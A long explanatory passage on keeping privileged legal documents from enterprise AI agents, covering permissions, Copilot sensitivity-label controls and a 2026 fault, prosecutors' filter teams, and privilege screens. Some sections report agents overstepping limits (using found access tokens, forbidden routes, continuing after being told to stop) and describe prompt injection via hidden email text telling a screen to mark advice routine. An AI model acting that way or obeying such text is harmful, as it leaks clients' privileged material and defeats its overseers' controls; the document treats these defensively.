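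The agent could then open files that the person asking is not allowed to open. WWT's *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra* describes this as reasonable for a batch job that runs with no person involved, but much worse when someone types a request into a chat window. An agent with its own access to the directors' drive would search it on behalf of anyone who can open the chat.

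The safest rule is to let the agent open a document only if both the user and the agent have permission. Where the software can't check both, a company can get close by giving the agent narrow permissions and letting only people who may already see all of its sources use it. Microsoft advises against setting the agent up as an ordinary member of staff, because access rules designed for human sign-ins do not apply correctly to agents.

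Even the overlap leaves a gap, because permissions on single documents cannot prevent an agent from inferring privileged advice by combining documents the user may see. The NIST draft raises as an open question whether a user who may see each item may also see what an agent makes of them together. For example, if a calendar entry mentions a mediation with supplier X and the accounts show a new reserve of $400,000, an agent that combines them could work out roughly what counsel advised without opening a privileged document.

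### When the software checks permissions

Search tools copy passages from the documents into an index in advance, then search the index instead of opening every file for each question. The software can check permissions when it builds the index, when someone asks a question, or both.

A check at indexing time can leave a document out of the index, so the agent has no copy of its text to find. A company should want this for its legal department's own document stores. For everything else, the software usually copies each document's list of permitted readers into the index, and that copy goes out of date. Microsoft says that for a site with more than 500,000 items, a change to Restricted Content Discovery may take over a week to reach search and Copilot. If a law firm bars a lawyer from a set of files on Tuesday, an index with Monday's permissions could keep supplying passages from them until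 it is updated.

When a user asks a question, the software can check the original system for whether that user may currently open each document it found. This is slower because the software has to check every result. The check must happen before any passage goes to the model. If the software only removes forbidden material from the finished answer, the model and its vendor have already received the text.

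The sensible arrangement is to leave the legal department's files out of the agent's index and check access to everything else when someone asks for it. Restricted Content Discovery hides a site but keeps its files in the organization's index so that lawyers can still search them for lawsuits, and only a setting keeps Copilot from returning them.

### One agent for everyone or one for each matter

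Law firms have long had to keep some of their lawyers away from certain files. For example, a firm that hires a lawyer who used to act for the other side in a case sets up an ethical wall, which locks that lawyer out of the case files and forbids colleagues to discuss the case with them. An AI assistant that serves the whole firm puts such walls at risk. Even if permission checks keep each lawyer's searches separate, an agent with a shared memory can pass notes from one side of the wall to the other.

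The stricter design gives each matter its own agent, with its own memory and logs and an identity that can open only that matter's files. This also makes it easier to comply with protective orders. When the case ends and the firm has to return or destroy the opponent's documents, it can delete everything belonging to that agent without searching a shared store. However, a firm with 500 open matters has 500 agents to manage, and none of them can check whether the firm has argued a point before in another matter.

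In Microsoft's system, a company creates separate agents from a template that holds the login credentials for all of them. Someone who steals those credentials may gain control of every agent made from the template (Compass Security, 2026), so a firm that acts for competitors should use a different template for each. Most companies usually need only one agent for the legal department and another for everyone else, plus one for each case whose protective order restricts AI tools.

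### Labels for documents that sit among business files

Blocking the agent from whole locations does not help with a privileged memo in a shared project folder, so the company needs a control that stays with the document. Microsoft's version is the sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email.

The label alone does not stop Copilot from processing a document. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* states that without an exclusion policy, Copilot and agents process every document the user can access, whatever its classification. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check whether any rule for Copilot refers to the label, and which rights the label grants, before they assure the legal department that its library is safe.

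The rule is a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. An administrator names the labels to exclude, and Microsoft says that Copilot then does not access the content of items that carry them or use it in answers. The documentation lists several limits:

- The item may still appear among the sources cited in an answer. A file called "Supplier X, weak claim, settle at 400k" gives away the advice in its title.
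- The policy covers only emails sent on or after January 1, 2025. In a dispute that began in 2023, the earliest advice falls outside it.
- It does not cover calendar invitations, or files stored anywhere but SharePoint and OneDrive.
- It does not scan the contents of a file that a user uploads with a question.
- Changes to a policy can take up to four hours to work.

Encryption gives finer control. A label can encrypt a document and set what each reader may do with it, and Microsoft says its AI tools return the content only if the user has the right to both view and extract it. Counsel can therefore give the purchasing manager only the right to view a memo, which lets her read it but keeps it out of Copilot's answers. This is the closest Microsoft's system comes to giving the person and the agent separate permissions. However, it also prevents the manager from copying text from the memo.

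All of this depends on someone having labeled the document, and in the example nobody had. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends to let companies exclude unlabeled items from answers by Cowork, its newer agent, if software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the control will arrive in January 2027. It will miss any unlabeled privileged document that the software fails to recognize as sensitive.

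### The Copilot fault of early 2026

The fault in Copilot Chat that came to light in January 2026 shows the risk of relying on an exclusion policy alone to keep an agent from opening a document. Microsoft rolled out the policy's extension to emails between June and September 2025, according to itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025), so the fault can have lasted about eight months at most.

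According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on January 21. On February 3, Microsoft's service advisory CW1226324 attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders seemed unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. The customers had followed the documentation, and Microsoft's alert, as quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Raises Data Loss Prevention Concerns*, confirmed that Copilot was summarizing emails that had a label and a policy in place.

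Those two folders can hold privileged material. A manager's Sent Items contain her questions to counsel. TechRadar notes that whole threads were presumably exposed, including incoming messages, which would mean counsel's answers were exposed as well. Her Drafts may contain questions she decided not to send.

The number of privileged emails Copilot read is not publicly known. According to TechInformed, the public copies of Microsoft's notices don't include the date the defect first appeared or the number of customers or emails affected. The notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service. GMX reports that the health service told the BBC that processed emails would have stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

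A Microsoft spokesperson gave a similar answer in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, saying that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson conceded that it "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is meant to exclude protected content.

The first statement is a fair point about leaks. Users got summaries of their own mail, which Microsoft was already storing, so the fault probably caused few companies to lose privilege. But the statement doesn't address the customers' complaint. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the question was whether the customer had authorized the AI to process the emails, and the customer's policy prohibited this.

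A company can have good reasons to let a person read a document but not her agent. The person knows that an email came from counsel and will probably think before repeating it. An agent's summary mixes the advice with ordinary business information and may drop the warning at the top. A protective order may also let an employee read an opponent's price list but forbid anyone to put it into an AI tool. The fault could have put a company in breach of such an order even though no unauthorized person saw the documents.

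Staff can often open more documents than anyone intended. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says he has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells protection against this, but his account fits what Microsoft itself says about oversharing.

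### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

The easiest control to add is a line in the agent's standing instructions, such as "do not open legal files". The agent often can't tell that a file is legal until it has opened it, as would have happened with counsel's memo, and the instruction has other problems even when the file's name shows that it is legal.

An instruction not to open privileged documents is text that the model weighs against other text, including the user's request and the contents of the documents. If the user asks for a full account of the dispute with supplier X, the request conflicts with the instruction, and no one can be sure which the model will follow. The result may also differ between runs. In the running example, an agent that opened 6,000 random documents a day would meet about 120 privileged ones. If it followed the instruction 99% of the time,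 it would still open one or two of them a day. A wrongly set permission, by contrast, usually causes the same error every time, so a test can find it.

Researchers have measured this mostly with coding agents, which work in folders of files and often have written rules to follow. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word file of rules with a gate, a filter that used no AI and that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Three agents worked on tasks that tempted them to overstep, for instance by using a service route marked "do not use" or an access token left in the files. Behind the gate, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules and 2 with them, and the gate blocked all of them. When Dhuri removed the gate and replaced the rules with a neutral text, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused 3.

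This is good evidence that the gate worked, but not much evidence about the rules. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file always ran behind the gate in these tests, so it is unclear how they would have behaved without the gate. The rules may have helped. In all 5 runs without the rules, one agent used a token it had found. It did so in none of the 5 runs with them, although in one of those it tried a more powerful token and the gate stopped it.

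Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested agents on 7,400 programming tasks and recorded, among other things, whether they read the right files. On code-writing tasks, they faulted the agents' reading in 22% to 33% of cases. That range overstates how often agents read too much, because it also counts agents that read too few files. They conclude that the remedy lies in the tools an agent can use, not in better prompts. Their remedy cut misbehavior by 52% for one agent and 32% for another, but it combined new tools with written guidelines, so the result does not show which caused the reduction.

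Neither experiment tested whether an agent would stay out of a confidential file when told to, which is the test a legal department would want. The closest real case is *Capconvert v. Brown*, in which an agent kept using a company's data after its user had told it to stop. For coding agents, *ContextCov* (2026) describes a way to turn written instructions into checks that software enforces.

Written instructions are still useful for things permissions can't do, such as telling the agent to stop and alert someone when a document turns out to contain legal advice. But they should not be the only thing keeping an agent out of a folder.

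### Planting documents to test the limits

A company can test its limits by planting a harmless document where the agent should not be able to go and then asking the agent for it. The blog Office365ITPros did this after Microsoft had fixed the Copilot fault. Its author sent an email with a Confidential label about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat what it could find. Copilot replied that there was an internal reference to the project but that it could not disclose the content. The policy had worked, though the answer still revealed that the email existed. The same test a few weeks earlier, on an email in Sent Items, would probably have exposed the fault, and the author remarks that it seems an easy test for Microsoft to have run.

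A good planted document contains an invented name and an odd figure, such as a settlement of $417,300, that appear nowhere else in the company. Testers can ask the agent about the name and spot the figure in its answer even if it paraphrases everything else. The company should put one in each location on its inventory, including a draft, a sent email, a meeting transcript and a business inbox. The company should never use real advice, because a failed test would then expose it.

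The tester needs to show that the agent would have found the document without the restriction. Bertram therefore has administrators ask Copilot a question and record its answer before they switch the policy on, then ask the same question afterwards. Without that first answer, "I couldn't find anything" may only mean that the search tool has not indexed the file yet. The second question should wait until the change has spread, which in Microsoft's system may take four hours for a policy and more than a week for a very large site.

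An administrator's account may have unusual permissions, so the test should run from an ordinary account, preferably one that has handled the document before. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot* recommends testing a hidden site from an account that recently viewed a file there, because that case used to fail. Some questions should name the planted project, and others should be the kind staff really ask. "Summarize where we stand with supplier X" is a better test than "show me the legal memo", because it leads the agent to the document without mentioning law.

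Then someone should read the log as well as the answer, because an agent may open a document and leave it out of its reply. In that case the vendor has the text and the user sees nothing odd. Microsoft's audit records list the files that Copilot accessed during an exchange and any labels on them. The tester should also check that the policy is set to block, because Microsoft ships its default Copilot policy, which checks users' questions for sensitive data, in a simulation mode that only logs what it finds.

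One round of tests is not enough, because later code changes can break protections that worked before. After the Copilot fault, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum how vulnerable such protections were, in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, and a volunteer moderator answered that "nothing can protect your data from code changes". A company can leave the planted documents in place and repeat the questions automatically every night and after each update.

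### What remains in the running example

Suppose the company blocks the agent from the legal department's own stores, meaning the lawyers' mailboxes, matter folders, legal-hold copies and backups. If those stores held 15,000 of the 20,000 privileged documents and nothing else, 5,000 would remain in business files. The number of documents the agent can open would fall from 1,000,000 to 985,000, and the privileged share from 2% to about 0.5%. The chance that 30 documents opened at random include a privileged one would drop from about 45% to about 14%. At 200 requests a day, each opening 30 documents, the agent would open about 30 privileged documents a day instead of 120.

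The actual benefit is probably smaller, because business staff rarely asked about the contents of matter folders, and the 5,000 remaining documents, including counsel's memo on supplier X, are in the inboxes and project folders that staff search every day. These documents are also harder to recognize as privileged, since they are not in a legal folder and often don't include a lawyer's name. A screen with 95% recall would now miss 250 documents instead of 1,000, but a screen that reached 95% on legal's own files would probably have lower recall on these.

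## A separate screen in front of the agent, on the model of government filter teams

Blocking the legal department's stores still leaves about 5,000 privileged documents in the running example, mixed in with 980,000 ordinary ones in inboxes and project folders. No rule about locations can pick them out, so a person or a program has to sort the documents before the working agent can open any. American prosecutors have long had the same problem. When investigators seize a suspect's computer, they also get the suspect's emails to a lawyer, which they must not read. Prosecutors therefore use a filter team of government staff who take no part in the investigation. The team removes the privileged material and passes on the rest.

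The rulings on filter teams do not bind a company that sorts its own files, but they are a good record of how such sorting fails. Defendants have challenged it, and judges have made the government explain what each person did.

### How a filter team works

*Office Policy on Implementation and Use of Filter Teams* (Duncan, 2018) sets out the procedure for federal prosecutors in eastern Kentucky, whose office Duncan led. A prosecutor who sees a reasonable possibility of privileged material must stop reading and tell the investigators to stop too. A senior lawyer then assigns a filter attorney from a different division or branch office, who works with a technician and an investigator from outside the case. The prosecutor writes the team a memo on the facts of the case and the privileges that may apply.

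Duncan calls the filter team "a one-way street". Prosecutors can brief it fully, but it can tell them nothing about its findings, only how far the review has got.

The filter attorney sorts the material into privileged, not privileged and potentially privileged, and treats anything questionable as potentially privileged. A log lists each item's date, sender, subject, category, kind of privilege and any Bates number. The team then sends the defendant's lawyer everything it proposes to release, and the lawyer has a reasonable time to object. If they disagree about an item, the filter attorney submits it to the court under seal.

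The Justice Department's manual did not require prosecutors to ask people whose files they had seized for their lawyers' names, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Teams Pose Privilege Risks For Defendants*. But Duncan tells his filter attorneys to ask for names, email addresses and search terms unless asking would harm the investigation.

### Keeping the screen and the agent apart

A company can copy most of this arrangement in software. The screen runs under its own account, which can read the inboxes and project folders. The working agent's account can open only a separate collection of documents that the screen has cleared, with each reader's permissions carried over, and it searches an index of that collection alone. The purchasing manager's question about supplier X would then return no passage from counsel's memo, because the memo would not be in the index.

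The screen and the agent also need separate memories and logs, so that the screen's notes about the memo cannot reach the manager. The one-way rule limits what the screen may report about a document it has held back. "Withheld: counsel's view that the claim against supplier X is weak" would reveal the advice, so the screen should report only that the agent cannot have the file. The manager may then not realize that her summary is incomplete. A fixed sentence under every answer, such as "This agent does not see legal documents," would warn her without hinting at what the screen withheld this time.

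A screen can fail if the agent keeps copies of privileged documents from before the screen was installed. In *Harbor Healthcare* (2021), a filter team had already given a company's privileged files to prosecutors, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the company should get them back. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022), the court reasoned that a filter team has no practical effect if the government keeps copies of the privileged documents. Similarly, an agent that ran for a year without a screen has an index, and perhaps a memory, full of unscreened text. The company using the agent has to delete both and rebuild them from the cleared collection.

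### Files the team could not open

*United States v. Sullivan* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, involved both careful and careless sorting. Prosecutors had already charged Leihinahina Sullivan, and she had a lawyer, so a magistrate judge approved a filter team for each of two searches.

In March 2019 two filter agents went through the papers in her house while the lead investigator waited outside. They put clearly unprivileged papers in a white box, doubtful ones in a gray box and clearly privileged ones in a black box. They left the black-box papers in the house and sent the gray-box papers under seal to Portland, Oregon. Only the white-box papers went to the lead investigator.

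The other search covered her iCloud account, which Apple copied for the government. A computer specialist searched the text for the names of Sullivan's former lawyers and sent the matches, along with every image, to a filter agent, Clint Kindred. Kindred opened the ordinary image files one by one. But 473 other images were in HEIC, a format common on phones, and his government computer lacked the software to open them. He looked at thumbnails too small to read, concluded that they revealed nothing privileged, and cleared all 473 for the prosecutors. Four were photographs of boards on which Sullivan had set out her defense strategy.

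The government first suggested that Sullivan had got the photographs from her family. Sullivan, by then representing herself, showed otherwise by going through the evidence discs on a court-provided laptop that had the software the agents lacked. A government lawyer eventually opened the files by emailing them to an iPhone.

Judge J. Michael Seabright wrote that "only documents known to be privilege-free should pass" to the prosecution. Kindred said he had followed the protocol, and Seabright replied that, if so, the protocol was "obviously wholly deficient". The judge suppressed all 473 HEIC files, including the harmless ones, partly as a deterrent. He left the rest of the account, more than 6,500 pages, in evidence and refused to dismiss the case, because no prosecutor had opened the four photographs.

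Software can easily repeat Kindred's mistake. A program that extracts text may return nothing for a scanned letter or a photograph, and a screen that searches that empty result for legal advice will find none. The screen should clear a document only after reading all of it and send everything else to quarantine. That includes password-protected attachments, voice memos, damaged files and documents in languages it handles badly. It also includes long email threads if the screen reads only the first few pages, since counsel's advice may be further down.

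Harm is most likely when the working agent can read more than the screen can. The prosecutors' computers in Hawaii could not open HEIC files either, which is probably why no harm followed. Many current models can read photographs, so if a text-only screen passed a photo of counsel's whiteboard as blank, the agent could still describe what was on it. Whenever the company upgrades the agent, it should check that the screen can still read everything the agent can.

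### When the sorters have an interest in the result

Kindred released files he could not read, but other filter teams have released material they could read. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, a filter team gave investigators tapes of lawyer-client conversations. In *United States v. Elbaz*, a Maryland case, a filter team passed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors, who examined some of them.

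The Fourth Circuit cited both cases in 2019 when it stopped the filter team that was reading the Baltimore defense lawyer's 52,000 emails. A magistrate judge had approved the team five days before the search, at the prosecutors' request and without hearing from the law firm. The team included prosecutors from another office of the same U.S. Attorney, a paralegal, tax and drug agents, and forensic examiners. It could send anything it considered unprivileged straight to the investigators.

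The appeals court found several faults. Settling a dispute about privilege is a judge's job, and the magistrate judge had given it to the side that stood to gain from a narrow view of privilege. Some of the people who could mark a document as unprivileged were not lawyers. The magistrate judge approved the team before the search, so she could not know that 99.8% of the emails would have no apparent link to the client under investigation. The government argued that the team needed to read unrelated emails for "context", but it had no authority for this. The court gave the review to the magistrate judge.

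In May 2026, federal judge Anthony Trenga upheld a magistrate judge's decision to search a reporter's devices himself rather than let a filter team do it (*In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). The FBI had seized two laptops, a phone and other equipment from Hannah Natanson of the *Washington Post* while investigating a government contractor for leaking classified documents. Trenga relied on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, since perhaps a handful of files mattered to the case and more than a thousand did not. But his ruling rested mainly on the First Amendment and the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for journalists' materials. Natanson and her newspaper did not appear to argue that the emails with lawyers on her devices were enough on their own to require a judge to do the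 search, so the ruling is of little help with ordinary privileged files.

A company that sorts its own documents isn't taking over a judge's role, because the privilege is its own, but it still has a conflict of interest. The purchasing department wants complete answers, and the people who run the agent will hear far more complaints about missing documents than about a privileged memo that gets through, because nobody may notice the memo. If they set how cautious the screen is, they will probably loosen it over time. The legal department should control that setting and find out what the inboxes hold before it approves the screen's rules.

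### Giving the privilege holder the first look

When a filter team sends doubtful documents to a judge and releases the rest, nobody checks the documents it releases. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Korf* (2021) recounts that the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, objected to such a protocol in 2006.

A federal judge in Mississippi stopped a filter team partly for this reason in *United States v. Ritchey* (2022). *Fox in the Privilege Henhouse*, a post on the lawyer's blog Presnell on Privileges, describes the case. Agents searched Kenneth Ritchey's pharmaceutical company in 2020, and prosecutors set up a filter team without asking the court. Less than two months after it began reading, the team gave investigators the documents it considered unprivileged, before Ritchey's lawyer could object. When the lawyer asked about the team's method, one member replied that it had used "attorney-specific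 search terms and generic terms". The judge threw out the protocol, ordered the prosecutors to return the documents and destroy their copies, and barred further review until the court approved a new protocol. Jenner & Block's *The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* adds that the government had not negotiated informally with the defense in good faith. But the judge did not want courts to do all the sorting, because that would be an "intolerable burden".

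The protocol in *Korf* reversed the order of work. In August 2020 agents searched the Miami offices of the Optima group of companies, including an in-house lawyer's office. They took about 125,000 pages, of which 7,688 were potentially privileged, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under the original protocol, the filter team would have held back only messages to or from lawyers. The magistrate judge thought this would miss lawyers' working papers and messages in which other staff passed on legal advice.

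Under his revised version, the companies received copies of everything in batches. They had 45 days to release what was not privileged and to list the rest in a log. The filter team could read the listed documents and challenge the companies' claims of privilege, but none of those documents could go to investigators unless the companies agreed or a court overruled their claims.

The government had objected that letting the companies go first would halt its investigation. The companies appealed because they did not want anyone in government to read their privileged files without their consent or a court's ruling. The Eleventh Circuit rejected their argument, calling the outcome "not even close". Most federal appeals courts had accepted filter teams in at least some cases, and under this protocol the team could not hand over a privileged document by accident. The court declined to judge other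 protocols in advance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia later cited *Korf* in *In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with Redacted* (2021), but found the government's proposed protocol insufficient.

An organization has to decide whose review can clear a document before the agent reads it. In *United States v. Satary*, a Medicare fraud case in Louisiana that Steptoe also describes, the court let the defendant check only documents in which he had a privilege of his own, such as his personal emails. His companies held the privilege in the rest. Likewise, the purchasing manager's approval should not be enough to release counsel's email to her agent, even if the email is in her inbox.

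No legal department could review every document before the agent reads it. At one document a minute, 985,000 documents would take a lawyer more than eight working years. If the screen cleared the plainly ordinary documents and left 2% for a person to decide, the department would have 19,700 to read, or about two months' work for one lawyer. But nobody would look at the documents that the screen cleared, which reintroduces the weakness that the Sixth Circuit criticized. The company can reduce the risk by regularly checking a sample of them. It can also follow Duncan's advice and get the names and addresses of every lawyer, past and present, before the screen starts, along with the code names of deals and disputes. Counsel can supply the code names, since a program or a purchasing manager may not recognize "Project Heron" as a lawsuit.

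### Finding a possibly privileged document and ruling on it

English law distinguishes between spotting a document that may be privileged and deciding whether it is. The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates large fraud and bribery cases in England, seized phones and a laptop from a company director, Colin McKenzie, after his arrest in 2015. The office normally quarantined such material on its own computer system and asked the owner for search terms. Technical staff who were not on the investigation then ran the terms and moved the matches to a closed folder, where an outside lawyer decided what was privileged. McKenzie refused to supply search terms and argued that outside specialists should do the searching as well.

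The High Court ruled against McKenzie in *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016). Lord Justice Burnett saw "a world of difference" between deciding that a document is privileged, which requires close attention to content and context, and identifying it as possibly privileged. The search could separate the possibly privileged files without anyone viewing them. The law required the office to run a system that could reasonably be expected to keep investigators from reading privileged material before an independent lawyer had reviewed it. The office did not have to prove that there was no real risk of a leak. The independent lawyer must come from outside the office, because the court had held in an earlier case that the office's own lawyers were not independent.

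A screen fits the first of these jobs well. It can pick out possibly privileged documents in bulk, and a lawyer can decide which of them to release. When the privilege is the company's own, a company lawyer can make that decision with little need for an outsider, since the company is free to share its legal advice with its own staff.

A neutral person should decide whether to release a document when the decision affects someone else's privilege. For example, a law firm's screen may hold back a document that one client's team wants and another client may be entitled to keep secret. Neither team should make that decision, but a partner who works for neither client could. If a joint-defense agreement covers the document, the other members should have a say.

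The High Court also mentioned that some of the office's technical staff could open the quarantined area, though their job gave them no reason to read the files. The judges would not assume bad faith. In a company, this kind of access matters more once administrators use AI agents, because an agent running under an administrator's account could open the quarantined area without anyone intending it. The company should deny those accounts access to the area or keep agents off them.

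### Keeping a record of each decision and each change

In the *Sullivan* search of the house, an agent wrote "lexus nexus" docs on the tag of a white-box evidence bag, apparently after the legal research service LexisNexis. Sullivan testified that her folder with that name held notes of discussions with a former lawyer. Nobody could find the folder, and neither filter agent could say exactly what the papers described on the tag were. Seabright found no wrongdoing, but only after further searches and a second hearing, which were needed largely because the only record was the few words on the tag.

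A screen can easily keep a much better record. For each document, it can log the date, the category, the reason, and who later released it. The Justice Department's ethics advisers, whom Duncan quotes, judge a filter team partly by whether the government can prove to a court that the screening took place. A company may need the same proof if an opponent says it was careless with its secrets. The log describes privileged documents, so the working agent must not be able to read it.

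The company also needs a record of changes to the screen. The Serious Fraud Office's cases can begin with up to 60 million documents, according to *An inspection of the handling and management of disclosure* (2024) by HMCPSI, the inspectorate of prosecutors. From 2009 the office searched them with a system called Autonomy. UKAuthority's *Serious Fraud Office reviews use of e-discovery software* identifies Autonomy as the software that, the Law Gazette reports, was set up so that a search for "bribe" missed the sentence "I have paid a bribe." because of the full stop. Some of the office's staff seem to have known, but nobody told the defense lawyers whom the office asked for search terms. The collapse of a case involving the security company G4S led the office to review at least 66 old cases.

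These accounts concern evidence that the searches may have missed, not leaks of privileged files. But the High Court examined the same system, Autonomy, in McKenzie's case. If the fault affected those searches too, a lawyer's surname at the end of a sentence would not have matched, and the email containing it could have gone to investigators.

The office now uses Axcelerate. Staff had altered Autonomy themselves, but they have kept Axcelerate at its default setup so that the supplier's records show when and why anything changed. Changes to a language-model screen need tracking too, because a vendor may update the model or a colleague may reword the screen's instructions. The log should record the model version and instruction version behind every decision, so that the company can find and recheck any documents a faulty version cleared.

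In 2018 the office also tried a program that looked for privileged documents in its Rolls-Royce investigation. The Serious Fraud Office's *AI-powered robo-lawyer helps step up the SFO's fight against economic crime* (2018) says that the program could process more than half a million documents a day and scanned for privilege 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer. The office also credited AI with a lower error rate than human lawyers working alone. These are the office's claims about its own tool, and the speed figures don't measure how many privileged documents the program missed. At half a million documents a day, a screen could process the running example's 985,000 documents in about two days.

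### The screen reads everything

A filter team protects privileged documents from prosecutors by having other government employees read them. A company's screen does not give the documents to an opponent, but it has to read every document, including those no agent would ever have opened, so where the screen runs matters a great deal.

If the screen uses a vendor's model, its first pass will send the vendor all 5,000 privileged documents in the running example within a couple of days. An agent that opened files at random would open about 30 privileged documents a day, so it would take more than five months to send as many. If a court later treats the vendor as an outsider, the screen will have put all 5,000 documents at risk. If the court treats the vendor as a host, the company will have lost little and will have kept counsel's advice from the purchasing manager and, through her, from supplier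 X.

The legal argument for the screen is stronger than the one for the purchasing agent. Judge Rakoff's remark in *Heppner* about AI tools that counsel directs fits a screen well if the screen works on the legal department's written instructions and exists to protect privilege. No court has ruled on such a screen, so the company should not rely on the argument if it has another choice.

Running the screen on the company's own computers avoids sharing documents with an outside vendor. Ordinary search software can first pick out documents with lawyers' names and addresses, and a model on the company's own machines can then read the rest. A model small enough for this will often be weaker than the best commercial ones, so it may miss more privileged documents. A business with few disputes and a strict vendor contract may be better off using the vendor's model, but a criminal defense firm should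 probably keep the work in-house.

Files under a protective order need separate treatment. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, giving an AI agent access to an opponent's files counted as submitting them, and the same reasoning could apply to a screen. If an order bans AI tools entirely, the screen is not allowed to read the files even to find out that the agent must not read them, so someone has to remove them beforehand, for example by searching for the Bates numbers on the opponent's documents.

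If the screen quarantines suspect documents by copying them all into one folder, a thief who gets into that folder could take the company's most sensitive business files at once. It is safer to leave the documents where they are and mark them as closed to the agent.

### What a program gets wrong differently

Judges' most common objection to filter teams is that the government's fox is guarding the henhouse, but this hardly applies to a program. The screen has no stake in the case, and it retains nothing from an interesting email about another client unless someone has given it a memory. It will also review the last document of the day the same way as the first. However, a program is more likely than a team of lawyers to have other faults.

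A screen and an agent that run on the same model will probably misread the same documents. Counsel might write to a colleague, with no heading or signature, "I'd let the March deadline go and offer them four". If the model mistakes that for a scheduling remark when it screens the message, it will probably do so again when it summarizes the inbox. Telling the agent to stop when it finds legal advice would then add little, because it would miss the same advice the screen missed. A different model, or a simple rule based on lawyers' email addresses, gives a more independent check.

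Text inside a document can also mislead a language model, because the model receives its instructions and the document as the same kind of input. Security researchers call this prompt injection when it is deliberate. Suppose supplier X adds a line in tiny type to its emails saying that automated systems should classify the message as routine correspondence. If the manager forwards one to counsel and counsel replies with advice, the supplier's line goes through the screen along with the advice. A colleague who writes "nothing legal here, just FYI" above a forwarded memo may mislead the model by accident. A phrase that misleads the model will do so in every document that contains it, whereas a human reviewer might be fooled only once.

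The company can limit the damage by restricting what the screen can do. It should have no tools, and it should read each document afresh, so that one file cannot affect how it judges the next. Its only output should be clear, hold or unreadable. Simple rules should overrule the model only to hold a document, so that a thread containing a lawyer's address stays closed to the agent until a lawyer releases it, even if the model would have cleared it.

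Filter teams also work through a fixed set of documents, while a company's files change all day. The screen may clear a draft letter to supplier X on Monday, and on Tuesday counsel may add a margin comment about the missed notice deadline. The screen therefore has to clear every new email and every edited version of a file before the agent sees it. The delay would be short for most messages and longest for those that need a lawyer's decision, which in a live dispute are likely to include some that the purchasing manager asks about.

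## How screens recognize privileged documents and how often they miss them

A screen that checks every new email and edited file needs a way to tell which documents are privileged. Lawyers have long searched documents for listed names and words and had people read them one at a time. Later they added software trained on their own decisions, and now they also use language models. Every method passes some privileged documents to the agent and holds back some ordinary ones.

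Recall is the share of all privileged documents that the screen catches. Precision is the share of the documents it holds back that are privileged. Suppose the company in the running example screens all 1,000,000 documents, including the legal department's own, with 90% recall and 40% precision. The screen catches 18,000 of the 20,000 privileged documents. Those 18,000 are 40% of what it holds back, so it holds back 45,000 in all, 27,000 of them wrongly. The other 955,000, including 2,000 privileged ones, go to the agent. An agent that opened 6,000 of these at random each day would open about 13 privileged ones a day, compared with 120 without the screen.

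A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The screen classifies 971,000 of the 1 million documents correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%. A screen that passed every document would be 98% accurate, because 98% of the documents are not privileged.

### Lists of names and words

The simplest screen applies the rule about lawyers' emails to every kind of document. Staff compile the names, email addresses and web domains of all the company's in-house and outside lawyers, and software holds back any document that contains one. The software can run on the company's own machines, and anyone can see why it held a document back.

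A screen that searches for lawyers' names can miss legal advice repeated by someone else. For example, a purchasing manager might read an email from counsel and write to a planner, "We'd probably lose against X because we missed the notice date." Her message repeats legal advice and may well be privileged, but it contains no lawyer's name.

Like the rule about lawyers' emails, a name list holds back many ordinary messages. *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) gives examples based on Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. An email about pending litigation from Enron's president, Jeff Skilling, to its general counsel, James Derrick, would be privileged. The same email would not be privileged if Skilling had also sent it to a personal friend with no role in the business. An email in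 which Derrick told Skilling only that he planned to resign to spend more time with his family would not be privileged either. A name list would hold back all three. It would also hold back business advice from in-house lawyers, such as an email in which counsel comments on a supplier's prices as a member of the negotiating team.

Keyword searches also look for phrases that often accompany legal advice, such as "attorney client" or "prepared at the request of counsel". Lawyers usually search for the beginnings of words, so a search for "priv" also finds "private" and one for "confid" finds "confident". Many companies put a confidentiality notice at the bottom of every email, and the same searches match those notices.

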